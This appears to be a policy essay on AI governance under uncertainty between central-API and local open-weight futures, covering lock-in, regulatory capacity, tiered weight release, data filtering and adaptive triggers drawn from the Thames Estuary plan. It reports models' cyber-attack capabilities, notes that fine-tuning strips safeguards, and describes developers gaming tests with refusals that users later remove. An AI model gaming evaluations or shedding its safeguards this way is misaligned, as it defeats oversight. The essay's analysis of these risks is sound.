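Winter and Bullock are therefore right that computers left the Act with little to regulate, but their account of how this happened is too simple. Personal computers had been on sale for over a decade by 1992, and Congress deliberately left them out as part of a compromise between industries. It didn't foresee that compressed music files and the internet would make computers the main way to copy music a few years later. The Act was also less an attempt to predict the future than Winter and Bullock suggest, because digital tape recorders existed and the industries were already fighting over them.

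The Act didn't lock anyone into digital tape, which most consumers never bought. But it is still in force, and in 2020 another appeals court had to decide whether it covered hard drives in cars. This fits Winter and Bullock's broader point that regulation tends to be "stickier" than people expect. A fixed training-compute threshold for AI could also remain in force after it stops being useful.

### How often does the worse technology win?

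The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that markets often get stuck with an inferior technology. In Arthur's second example, they would expect the owner of B to pay the first users to adopt it, then recover the money later by charging more. If nobody does this, switching may cost more than it is worth, in which case staying put is efficient. They counted an inefficiency as a market failure only if people could profitably have corrected it, and they said nobody had demonstrated such a case.

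Their main target was the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) had brought to economists' attention. Puffert sets out both sides. In David's account, the layout was designed partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming. Typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first, so offices bought QWERTY machines for the trained typists, which led more people to learn QWERTY. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, never won more than a small share of users, although experiments seemed to show it was much better.

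Liebowitz and Margolis showed that those experiments were dubious. The ergonomic studies they cited gave Dvorak an advantage of only 2 to 6 percent, and they argued that retraining typists would never pay for itself. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, later put the advantage at about 10 percent. So QWERTY is probably somewhat worse than the alternatives, but nobody has shown that the world should have switched.

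Their case against David's account of how QWERTY won was weaker. They suggested that rival keyboard makers could have offered their own typing lessons, but gave no evidence that any did in the years that mattered. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) replied that such critics had misunderstood the issue. He and Puffert care mainly about whether early events have lasting effects. Early events can have such effects even when nobody could have done better at the time.

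The coal wagons are a better candidate for a market failure than QWERTY. The potential savings were large, and the switch happened quickly once the government changed who owned the wagons. But Scott didn't calculate whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the law earlier, so the case doesn't quite meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard.

A regulator can accept most of this criticism and still worry about lock-in. All of Australia's railway gauges worked, but the colonies still faced an enormous bill because they had chosen different ones. A provider regime could be a sensible choice today and become very expensive to leave if local models spread.

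The market remedy, in which the owner of a promising technology pays for its early use and may profit later, is also weaker for public institutions. Nobody owns a resilience regime or can charge hospitals later for attacks that never happened, so a government would have to make the early investment itself. However, AI's early settling on central services or on local models is not by itself evidence that the market has produced a bad result.

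### Which AI investments could serve either future

Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, a little over €4 billion each, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Private spending is much larger. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the biggest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

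Sunk cost will tend to keep these centres open even if they turn out to be a mistake. Suppose a centre costs 30 a year to run and owes 70 a year on its debt, but falling demand cuts its income to 50 (illustrative numbers). The centre can't pay its lenders in full, but it still earns 20 more than it costs to run. If the owner goes bankrupt, a buyer can take over at a lower price and keep it running. Overbuilding could therefore keep central services cheap for years and slow a move to local models. The effect would fade as the chips wore out, since nobody would replace them unless the income covered their full cost.

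Borrowing can also create political interests. Bondholders expect payment in either future, and if they include pension funds and insurers, a government may hesitate to adopt policies that would draw customers away from the data centres. The Bank of England has warned that AI borrowing adds to risk in the financial system.

Power companies and customers make matching investments too. Power companies build lines to a new data centre, and customers write software around one provider's service. The software is often easier to change than a railway was. Many companies that host open-weight models accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, which can save a customer from rewriting a whole program to switch providers.

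In a local-model future, how much of a data centre stays useful would depend on where the models run. The centre may keep most of its customers if hospitals and companies rent its machines to run open-weight models, but it will lose far more of them if people mainly run models on laptops and phones.

| Asset | Usefulness in a local-model future |
|---|---|
| Power connection | High, if another large electricity user wants the site |
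| Building and cooling | Moderate: suits hosted models and other computing, but costly to convert to anything else |
| General-purpose AI chips | Moderate: can run almost any model, but lose value quickly and don't fit in a laptop |
| Chips designed around one company's software | Low, unless that company rents them out |
| Software for monitoring one provider's customers | Low, unless hosting companies can adapt it |
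| Engineers and technicians | High, if they can move to other employers |

The order of construction also matters. Suppose a public centre costs 100 (again, an illustrative number): 60 for chips, 25 for the building and 15 for the power connection. Three years later, most users have moved to laptops. The chips have lost 30 percent of their value each year, so they are worth about 21. The building is worth half its cost and the power connection 90 percent, for a total of about 47, so the government has lost about 53.

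If the government had bought only half the chips at first, it would have spent 70 and could recover about 36, for a loss of about 34. Buying the chips in stages saves about 20 in this future without delaying the power connection, which may take years to arrange. If central services win instead, the centre will have had only half its chips for three years, though the government can then buy newer and better chips for the other half.

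## Building regulatory capacity that serves either future

A government can buy chips in stages, but it can't recruit AI specialists and pass laws within a few weeks of learning which future it is in. It has to prepare some staff, information and legal powers in advance, and it will waste the least by choosing those that are useful in either future.

### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI call their plan for doing this "radical optionality". Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

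1. AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what harm or good it will bring, or how best to manage it.
3. A technology with so much military importance will need some government oversight sooner or later.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so a government that waits for the technology to arrive will start too late.

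Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate competently later. They think this makes people safer without slowing innovation, because hiring experts and collecting information costs taxpayers money but places little burden on developers. The plan is radical in scale. They would spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it, because even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing could pay for itself many times over.

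The fourth assumption matters most here and is hard to dispute, but the third is shakier. Winter and Bullock defend it by noting that hardly anyone would let private buyers purchase nuclear weapons. But a state that can guard uranium can't guard files that thousands of people have already copied. The comparison suggests that governments will want to oversee powerful AI, but not that overseeing its developers will always work.

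The case for unlimited spending is also incomplete, because skilled people are scarce even when money isn't. A specialist who spends the week testing a model can't also spend it securing a hospital. So a government still has to ask which measures would remain useful in each future.

### How the measures hold up

| Measure | Value in a central-service future | Value in a local-model future |
|---|---|---|
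| Expert staff | High | High |
| Model testing | High | High |
| Flexible definitions | High | High |
| Whistleblower protection | High | Moderate, mostly before release |
| Reporting by large developers | High | Low, except for notice of new releases |
| Security of model weights | High | Low once an equally capable model is public |
| Limits on early preemption of state law | Moderate | High |

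Staff are the safest thing for a regulator to spend money on, though both the US and the EU struggle to hire them. Private employers can pay many times a government salary. Bullock (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart. One of the essay's cheaper ideas is a "reserve corps" of outside experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. A reserve suits a regulator that doesn't know which future is coming, because the regulator can draw on both people who can audit a provider and people who can repair a water company's software without employing them all full-time.

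Model testing has already proved useful on an open-weight model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes jointly examined its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 never ran code of its own choosing in 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the most capable comparison models did so in 20 on average. The article adds that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. In either future, a regulator would want to know both what a model can do and whether its safeguards work.

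The testers ran only a selection of their tests because of how K3 was hosted. Once the weights are public, a government with enough hardware can run any test it wants and fine-tune the model as an attacker would, but by then the results can only guide defence.

Reporting depends much more on the central-service future. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed, developers of the most advanced models would have told the Commerce Department about their safety tests and security. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Those emails would cover much of what matters if five companies run most of the capable AI. If thousands of people run it, a developer's report would cover the model before release but little of what happened afterward, and an American rule wouldn't bind Moonshot. Advance notice of a weight release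 would still be valuable, because it would give defenders time to patch their systems.

Weight security protects a model from theft. Its value depends on the open-weight lag, since a thief gains nothing by stealing a model that has a free equivalent. If the equivalent will arrive in four months, theft gives an attacker access at most four months early. That could still matter a lot during a race to patch software. Security is worth more for models that companies keep for internal use, because a public equivalent may take much longer to arrive.

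Whistleblower protection is also most useful for unreleased models, whose dangers may be known only to employees. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can look for many of those dangers themselves. California's current AI law, SB 53, gives special protection only to staff who work on catastrophic risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report "substantial and specific" dangers even when no one has broken a law.

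The last measure concerns preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023) and probably would neither have repealed the ban nor replaced it. They want Congress to settle on a federal approach first, then override only the state laws that conflict with it. In a central-service future, one federal regime could eventually handle most of the regulation. In a local-model future, states would have a larger role because they oversee many of the hospitals and utilities that attackers would target. A broad ban on state AI rules might have stopped a state from setting security standards for hospitals that run their own models.

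### Adding a resilience counterpart

Winter and Bullock present their approach as one that would work in a wide range of futures. It doesn't depend much on how fast AI will advance or how dangerous it will be, the uncertainties they had in mind, but it depends more on who will run the models. Reporting, whistleblower protection and security for model weights all deal with the companies that make AI, and no measure on their list would help a hospital withstand an attack. They do discuss the programmer Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive technology, but as something a well-prepared government might choose later.

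The staff of an agency built to this plan would know a lot about developers but little about the likely victims of their models. If the local-model future arrived, they might still recommend licensing developers, because that would be the work they understood.

A regulator focused on resilience would collect reports from hospitals, utilities and hosting companies of attacks in which AI seemed to play a part. The government would keep a list of the essential services that rely on open-weight models, so that it could warn them when someone found a fault in a model they use. A small team would practise emergency patching with a few hospitals each year, and the testing institute would have enough chips to run and fine-tune the largest public models.

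None of this restricts developers, so it passes Winter and Bullock's test of improving safety without slowing innovation. Their argument for generous spending applies to it at least as well as to weight security, since criminals will attack old software in both futures. A single government agency could do both jobs and pay only once for offices, computer systems and senior managers, which would avoid part of the fixed-cost problem that can make a hybrid regime fail.

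### Does capacity invite premature regulation?

Some people would rather not give a government this much capacity, because an agency with the tools to regulate may start using them where they aren't needed. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures only gather information, and that elected politicians can supervise the agency. Bullock admits that he can't promise nobody will abuse the new powers. He expects AI companies to benefit anyway, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, the companies will be better off with a regulator that can act precisely.

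The American government's restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 support part of this reply. Officials imposed them with existing export-control powers, which shows that a government can intervene abruptly without a purpose-built AI regulator. Officials with more expertise might have foreseen that Anthropic would have to cut off every customer. But this is a single case, and better-informed officials might intervene more often even if they made fewer mistakes.

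A legislature can reduce the danger by letting the agency collect reports and test models from the start, but requiring a further vote, or a condition set in advance to be met, before it can license developers or block a release. Winter and Bullock were similarly cautious, leaving broader emergency powers out of their plan because a government could turn them against its critics. That concern also affects whether citizens would accept the agency as legitimate.

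### California's $100 million threshold

Every AI law has to define which models it covers, and a definition written for one future can be hard to change when another arrives. For example, California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024, would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would not have had that control over copies of published weights on other people's machines.

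According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing would cost at least $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the cost threshold. Earlier versions had no cost threshold. Winter and Bullock think legislators added it to reassure start-ups that the law would affect only very large businesses.

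Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that a law aimed at the most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Less than four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. The final training run of R1's base model had apparently cost under $6 million. The agency couldn't have brought such a model under the law even by lowering the compute threshold to zero, because the model would still have cost too little to meet the cost condition.

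Winter and Bullock overstate slightly when they say that R1 would have made the $100 million cutoff more or less obsolete. The law would still have applied to the most expensive American models, and R1's low cost doesn't show that it was dangerous. But the gap would have grown. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, as in the estimate Kembery cited, a model that cost $100 million to train in September 2024 could have been matched for about $14 million two years later, even with no fall in the price of computing.

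Winter and Bullock propose letting an agency write the definition and update it regularly. Legislators don't always want this. When California later took up SB 53, a narrower bill, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation, to satisfy opponents. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill records both this change and an increase from $100 million to $500 million in the revenue at which a company counts as a large frontier developer. A revenue test works best in a central-service future, because a company that gives away a very capable model may not earn much from it.

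Opponents of flexible definitions reasonably worry that an agency that can redefine its own authority might extend it to every start-up. As a compromise, the legislature could state the purpose of the threshold and set a range within which the agency may move it. Larger changes could take effect at once but lapse after a year unless the legislature approved them. That would have let California respond to R1 in weeks without giving the agency unlimited discretion.

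### Fixed and updatable terms in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines both approaches. Officials can amend its annexes and many of its procedures, and the European AI Office has wide discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk". But the decision to attach duties to models, rather than to the companies that make them, is written into the Act itself. Winter and Bullock see this as a mistake because it is often unclear whether altering a model creates a new one, with all the duties that follow, or only a new version of the old one.

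Whether the law should regulate the company or the model depends on which future arrives. A central provider may update its service constantly, so regulating the company is simpler than deciding each time whether the model is new. In a local-model future, a rule about companies would stop covering a model once other people began modifying it, while a rule about models could still apply to the weights. The EU has fixed its rules to the model, which suits the local-model future better. If a law let the regulator attach duties to either the company or the model, legislators would not have to choose between them.

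### Rules that apply to both APIs and published weights

A regulator can write a gateway rule, which applies however a model reaches its users. It works like a third rail that lets trains of two gauges share a route.

The simplest kind of rule sets duties for a particular use of AI. A hospital that relies on AI to recommend drug doses could be required to test it on past cases and have a pharmacist check unusual results, whether the model runs on Anthropic's servers or the hospital's own computers. Newsom had also complained that SB 1047 took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. These rules would constrain hospitals, banks and other lawful users, but not criminals.

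Another kind of rule imposes duties based on what a model can do. For example, any developer whose model might be able to carry out a major cyberattack would have to submit it for testing before offering it through an API or publishing its weights. The test would be the same for both, but the pass mark would be stricter for publishing the weights because nobody can reverse it.

A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much stricter it might need to be. Suppose a model turns out to be dangerous and would do an amount of harm h a year if nobody monitored it. If the model is behind an API, the provider stops 80 percent of the harm and withdraws the model after three months. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody stops any of the harm, and the model stays useful to attackers for two years.

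harm through an API = 0.2 × 0.25 × h = 0.05h

harm from published weights = 1 × 2 × h = 2h

If society will accept harm of at most 100, the regulator can allow an API launch when h is up to 2,000 but publication only when h is up to 50, a limit 40 times stricter. A provider that stopped no misuse and never withdrew a dangerous model would not qualify for the looser limit.

Such a rule would fit the way some developers already work. Moonshot offered K3 as a service 11 days before its planned weight release, and K3.1 Pro 12 days before. A regulator could lengthen this gap to, say, 60 days. Misuse through the API would give early evidence of what the model could do, and defenders would have two months to patch. The developer would lose less than it might fear, since only it could sell access during those months.

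One government can't impose the gap on a foreign developer, but it can forbid hosting companies on its territory from serving a model whose developer skipped the gap. The developer would then lose customers.

### Tiered release and the open-weight framework

Two proposals go into more detail about who should get a model and when. Özcan and colleagues, in a report published in July 2025 and republished in February 2026, want models to be more open the safer they are shown to be. Most models could remain free to download. Riskier models with real scientific value would go only to verified researchers, as the UK Biobank does with medical data, or stay in a "sandbox" where researchers can experiment without receiving the weights. The most dangerous models might never qualify for open release.

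One proposal is for government AI safety institutes to develop the tests and thresholds, because companies currently reach very different decisions on their own. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 model might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1 beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. General benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest, but no one was required to test for this before its release.

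The second proposal, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), is a joint work of the safety group Concordia AI and Z.AI, a developer that publishes model weights. It sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, but should release a yellow one in stages or to selected users, and hold back a red one. A model's zone depends jointly on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society can absorb.

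Both proposals would restrict a model's weights at a point where API access might still be acceptable. Tse and colleagues, who explain why in more detail, argue that a regulator can judge a closed model as the provider runs it, with its safeguards on, but must judge an open-weight model by what a well-funded attacker could make of it by fine-tuning. A single such attacker could publish an altered version that unskilled people can use.

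The proposals differ most over resilience. Özcan and colleagues recommend investing in it, while Tse and colleagues make the threshold for publishing a model depend on it, so a model too dangerous to publish this year could be acceptable next year if hospitals improve their defences. This gives a government that wants more open models a reason to pay for patching. But published weights reach every country at once. A threshold that suits Singapore could leave a poorer country exposed, and the framework doesn't settle whose resilience should count.

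Tse and colleagues also compare each model with those already available, and ask for lighter checks when it adds little danger. This is sensible for one release but, as they recognise, risky over a long series. If each of ten releases is 10 percent more dangerous than the one before, each adds little, but the last is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model that preceded the first.

Z.AI took the staged approach with its own model, GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened access and opened an API, and it published the weights last. Staging gave defenders some time but didn't make the model safe to publish, since researchers used it to turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

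The framework is voluntary, and a developer that wants to publish has an incentive to rate its own model green. A regulator could combine the two proposals by having a public institute set the thresholds and check the results, and by using Tse and colleagues' worst-case analysis to design the tests.

### Can private bodies do the work?

A government might hope to leave this testing to private organisations. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that AI governance should rely on private mechanisms at least as much as on law. In his scheme, and in a similar one from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, government-licensed private regulators would oversee AI companies. These regulators could pay higher salaries than a ministry and change their rules faster.

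Winter and Bullock support the idea but point out that both schemes need a competent public office to choose the private regulators and remove bad ones. A developer that can choose its regulator will prefer a lenient one, so the office needs enough expertise to repeat some of the tests itself.

Private governance also works better in a central-service future. Joining these schemes would be voluntary, and a large provider might join to reassure its customers, but the thousands of people running a downloaded model have no such reason. Private regulators could still certify hosting companies, and insurers could require hospitals to meet security standards, but neither would help a town whose water company had no insurance and no engineers. A public agency would therefore still be necessary, though private bodies could allow it to be smaller.

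### Removing hacking material before release

Users can fine-tune away most safeguards on an open-weight model once it is released. Tse and colleagues note that techniques for erasing knowledge from a finished model have also failed, in some cases after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the initial training data works better. In recent studies, models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far more strongly, with no loss on unrelated tasks.

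Moonshot AI tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. It traced the improvement to security material in the data for the middle stage of training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

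It then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. In each task, the model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The programs included the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) reports the results and those of two other open-weight models in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

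| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. But without them the model would have scored 57 points higher than K3, and they prevented only a sixth of that gain. An attacker whose model fails on one flaw in five can usually move on to another.

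The reduction may also be less durable than the studies of filtered data suggest. Those models were never trained on the dangerous material, whereas K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it started with whatever hacking knowledge K3 had. A testing institute could measure durability by fine-tuning the released model on hacking exercises and recording how much training it takes to regain the lost 9.5 points. Even if the reduction is durable, users could still supply the missing information, for instance by giving the model a hacking manual.

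*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports Moonshot's stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative to what other developers have released, so whenever a closed developer releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can publish a better one too, whether or not hospitals have patched their systems. A regulator that relied on this principle would let Anthropic and OpenAI decide how dangerous open-weight models may become.

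The cuts also hurt defenders, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations check old software that nobody else examines. A developer could reduce this harm by keeping the uncut version on its own servers for verified defenders and publishing only the weaker one.

Regulators could ask every developer to make the same comparison between models trained with and without the removed material before publishing weights. If the material was removed late in training, as in Moonshot's case, the developer would need to repeat only the later stages. Testing a removal made at the start would require training the whole model twice, so a regulator would probably have to accept a comparison between two much smaller models.

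## Signals and triggers for changing course

A regulator with trained staff and the means to test models still has to decide when to change regimes. If it waits until the old regime has clearly failed, the new one may arrive years late, but if it moves at the first hint of change, it may spend heavily on a regime it turns out not to need.

Water planners have a method for this problem. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposed that planners commit only to short-term actions and agree in advance on a framework for choosing later ones. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) adds that comparing several possible sequences of decisions helps overcome "policy paralysis", because nobody has to settle the whole plan at the start.

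### How adaptive pathways work

Planners begin by finding the conditions in which each policy stops meeting its minimum standard. Suppose the earlier illustrative scores for the provider and resilience regimes change in a straight line as x, the share of serious AI use that no provider controls, goes from 0 to 1:

provider regime = 90 − 70x

resilience regime = 35 + 45x

With a minimum of 50, the provider regime is acceptable until x reaches 57 percent, and the resilience regime is acceptable once x exceeds 33 percent. A government needs to switch only if it has no hybrid that meets the minimum in both futures.

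The next step is to map which policies can follow which. Planners often draw this as a metro map, where each policy is a line that ends when the policy fails, and stations show where the government can change lines. In this example, the government has to change from the provider regime to the resilience regime while x is between 33 and 57 percent. The map also helps planners avoid dead ends. For instance, a government that required a licence to publish any weights might later find that defenders had no local tools to switch to.

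Planners then choose signals that warn of a coming change and work out how early they must start. Suppose x rises by 2 percentage points a month and a resilience regime takes 18 months to build. In that time x will rise by 36 points, so work has to start by the time x reaches 21 percent. At that point the provider regime still scores 75 and the resilience regime would score under 45, so the government has to start replacing a regime that seems to be working well with one that would still fail. If x rose by 4 points a month, as it might once the market had tipped, work would have to start about four months before there was any local use.

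### The Thames Estuary plan

London has used a plan of this kind since 2012. The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that close across the river to keep out dangerously high tides. The barrier and more than 300 kilometres of walls and embankments protect about 1.4 million people. The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, doesn't know how fast the sea will rise, so its Thames Estuary 2100 plan sets out several possible sequences of work.

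Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how the planners set the dates. For each cause of flood risk, they choose something measurable, such as mean sea level, and the value at which they would have to act. They list the possible responses and estimate how long each would take to plan and build. Then

decision date = date the threshold is expected − lead time.

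Since the first of those dates is uncertain, they use the early end of its range. They also try to keep alternatives available, for example by reserving land for schemes they may never build and by building new walls on foundations that could carry taller ones.

One threshold is the number of times the barrier can close in a year. If it closes too often, engineers have too little time to maintain it, and it may fail when London needs it. The planners first used a limit of 70 closures a year and later cut it to an average of 50. They can stay below the limit by raising the river walls upstream, which lets them leave the gates open for higher tides.

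The yearly count of barrier closures is a poor signal on its own. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) records 50 closures in the year to mid-2014, but the barrier closed more than ten times in only two other years since 1982. By 2020, closures had still not shown a statistically significant increase. Starting work after a single year with 50 closures would have been decades too soon. The planners instead forecast the average number of closures. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe a program that simulates many combinations of tides, storm surges and forecasting errors. Partly because of its results, the deadline for raising the upstream walls was brought forward by 15 years.

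The Environment Agency reviews the ten indicators in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and the whole plan every ten. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the results of the first full review.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Time needed to plan higher defences downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
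| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | By 2070 | By 2070 |

The planners had misjudged their lead times as well as the river. The original plan allowed 20 years between choosing an option for the barrier and having it in operation, and the update allows 30.

These dates may have to change again. In August 2026, Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than expected. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, the same report put the cost at £20 billion or more. If a replacement still takes 30 years, the government should choose one between 2020 and 2030, but the current deadline of 2040 would leave only 10 to 20 years.

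The reviews found several mistakes in time to correct them, which is good evidence for the method. But the plan hasn't yet reached its most expensive decision. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018), who work in the field, quote a finding that "very little work" had evaluated how useful such pathways are to decision-makers.

A trigger also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. The plan is non-statutory (Hassall, 2023), and the Environment Agency maintains only 12 percent of the estuary's fixed defences. In London, an 1879 law lets it repair a neglected wall and charge the owner, but elsewhere it has no express power to force owners to do the work. A health ministry would have the same difficulty if a signal indicated that it should patch computers owned by independent hospitals.

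### The latest date to start

The same subtraction works for AI. A regulator wants its defences ready before attackers can get a dangerous capability from a model that nobody can withdraw. That happens when an open-weight model catches up with the first closed model to have the capability, so

latest start = date a closed model reaches the capability + open-weight lag − lead time.

Suppose a patching programme takes 18 months to set up and the open-weight release comes 3 to 6 months after the closed model. The work must then begin 12 to 15 months before the closed model reaches the capability. A government that starts when the closed model appears will leave hospitals exposed for 12 to 15 months, or for 18 months if it waits for the open-weight release.

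Faster measures can start later. The lead times in this table are illustrative, and the lag is again 3 to 6 months.

| Measure | Lead time | Latest start, relative to the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Order hosting companies to monitor a model's use | 1 month | 2 to 5 months after |
| Extend an existing patching programme | 6 months | Between 3 months before and the same day |
| Set up a patching programme | 18 months | 12 to 15 months before |
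| Replace old hospital computer systems | 48 months | 42 to 45 months before |

Shared capacity is valuable partly because it shortens lead times. A government that already has a small patching team can wait a year longer than one that has to build a team from nothing.

The time a capability takes to reach home computers gives regulators longer to prepare for uses that hosting companies would otherwise catch. If it takes one to two years, an 18-month programme against unmonitored use can start between 6 months before and 6 months after the closed model appears. But regulators can count on that extra time only if hosts monitor their customers.

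To start a year early, a regulator needs to predict when the closed model will arrive. One way is to set the trigger at a lower level of the same ability. Mozilla found that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, which means it grows by a factor of 4.5 in 12 months and 6.6 in 15. If analysts decided that a model became dangerous once it could complete 40-hour hacking tasks (an invented limit), the programme should start when the best closed model can complete tasks of about 6 to 9 hours.

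This relies on hacking ability improving steadily, which it doesn't always do. The jumps that AISI recorded in April 2026 would have removed much of the warning. Testing models before release would restore some of it. If a company lets government testers use a model four months before selling it, the testers learn of a jump four months before the public does.

The Thames planners' experience suggests that errors in the lead time may matter even more. They doubled or tripled their estimate of how long it would take to plan the downstream defences. If the 18-month programme took 36 months, it would have to start 30 to 33 months before the closed model, and nobody can forecast AI that far ahead with much confidence. So for the slowest measures the rule will often mean starting now, which is much easier to justify for patching than for a public data centre.

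### What to watch

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI can measure the open-weight lag by giving open and closed models the same tests. For the timing rule, they should use the lag on the dangerous skill itself, since it can be much shorter than the general average.

The measured lag could also shrink if leading companies stopped releasing new models. Open-weight models would catch up with the last public ones and the lag would seem to vanish, even though the companies' internal models were still far ahead. A change in the tests can have a similar effect, just as the Environment Agency found that a better estimate of today's water levels could move its deadlines even when the forecast rise in sea level stayed the same.

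Developers on both sides could game this signal. A closed company that wanted its open rivals restricted could delay its own releases to make the lag look shorter. An open-weight developer could train its model to refuse hacking tasks, knowing that users would soon remove the refusals. Testers can guard against this by fine-tuning the model before they test it.

**Capability on consumer hardware** is the easiest of the four signals to check, because any university can buy a popular laptop and a gaming card and run the best models that fit. Other laboratories can repeat the test, so a false result is unlikely to last. The test can still mislead, since developers may tune small models to well-known benchmarks, and a laptop that can complete a task may take days to do it. Testers should therefore use private tasks with a time limit, and run the compressed copies that people download.

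Nobody has a good way to measure **the share of use outside the major providers**. Providers and hosting companies can count the tokens they process, but a model on a private machine leaves no central record, and monitoring those machines directly would be a serious intrusion. Surveys of hospitals and businesses are a better source, though they miss criminal use. Download counts are unreliable because automated requests can easily inflate them, and because a company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines.

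Customers of a hosting company that monitors use shouldn't count as unsupervised merely because the model's weights are public. Closed providers that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate how much use has moved elsewhere. This signal can show whether a provider regime still covers most lawful users, but it provides little information about the few who might do serious harm.

**Incidents traced to modified models.** Police and security firms can investigate attacks, and a public agency can collect their reports. A confirmed attack is hard to dismiss, so it can help persuade a legislature. But the evidence comes after the harm, too late for measures that take a long time to put in place. A low count may also only mean that investigators can't tell which model an attacker used. The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed, but an investigator who saw only the damage could easily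 have blamed an altered open-weight model.

A campaign to encourage reporting would raise the number of reported attacks even if attacks didn't increase. Victims may hide incidents to protect their reputation, or blame advanced AI to excuse poor security. The agency should keep confirmed cases separate from suspected ones, and record how many attacks it couldn't trace at all.

Lag and consumer capability are better signals for starting slow preparations because they can change before anyone is hurt. Incidents are better for deciding whether to escalate a response already under way.

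### False alarms and missed alarms

The barrier's operators allow for error in their high-tide forecasts, so they sometimes close the gates for a tide that turns out to be harmless. These false alarms use up part of the yearly limit on closures. The plan assumes that by 2040 every forecast will be accurate to within 0.2 metres. If forecasts are less accurate than that, the agency may have to raise the upstream walls sooner.

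How many false alarms a regulator should accept depends on what they cost. Let p be the probability that the danger is coming, F the cost of acting needlessly and M the extra loss from failing to act in time. Acting is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M).

Suppose an emergency patching team causes a loss of 5 if nobody needs it, and not having one causes a loss of 95 if somebody does. The government should set up the team once the chance of needing it exceeds 5 percent. If a public data centre causes a loss of 50 when it isn't needed, and not having one causes a loss of 50 when it is, the government should wait until the chance of needing it exceeds 50 percent. The same signal could therefore justify one measure but not another.

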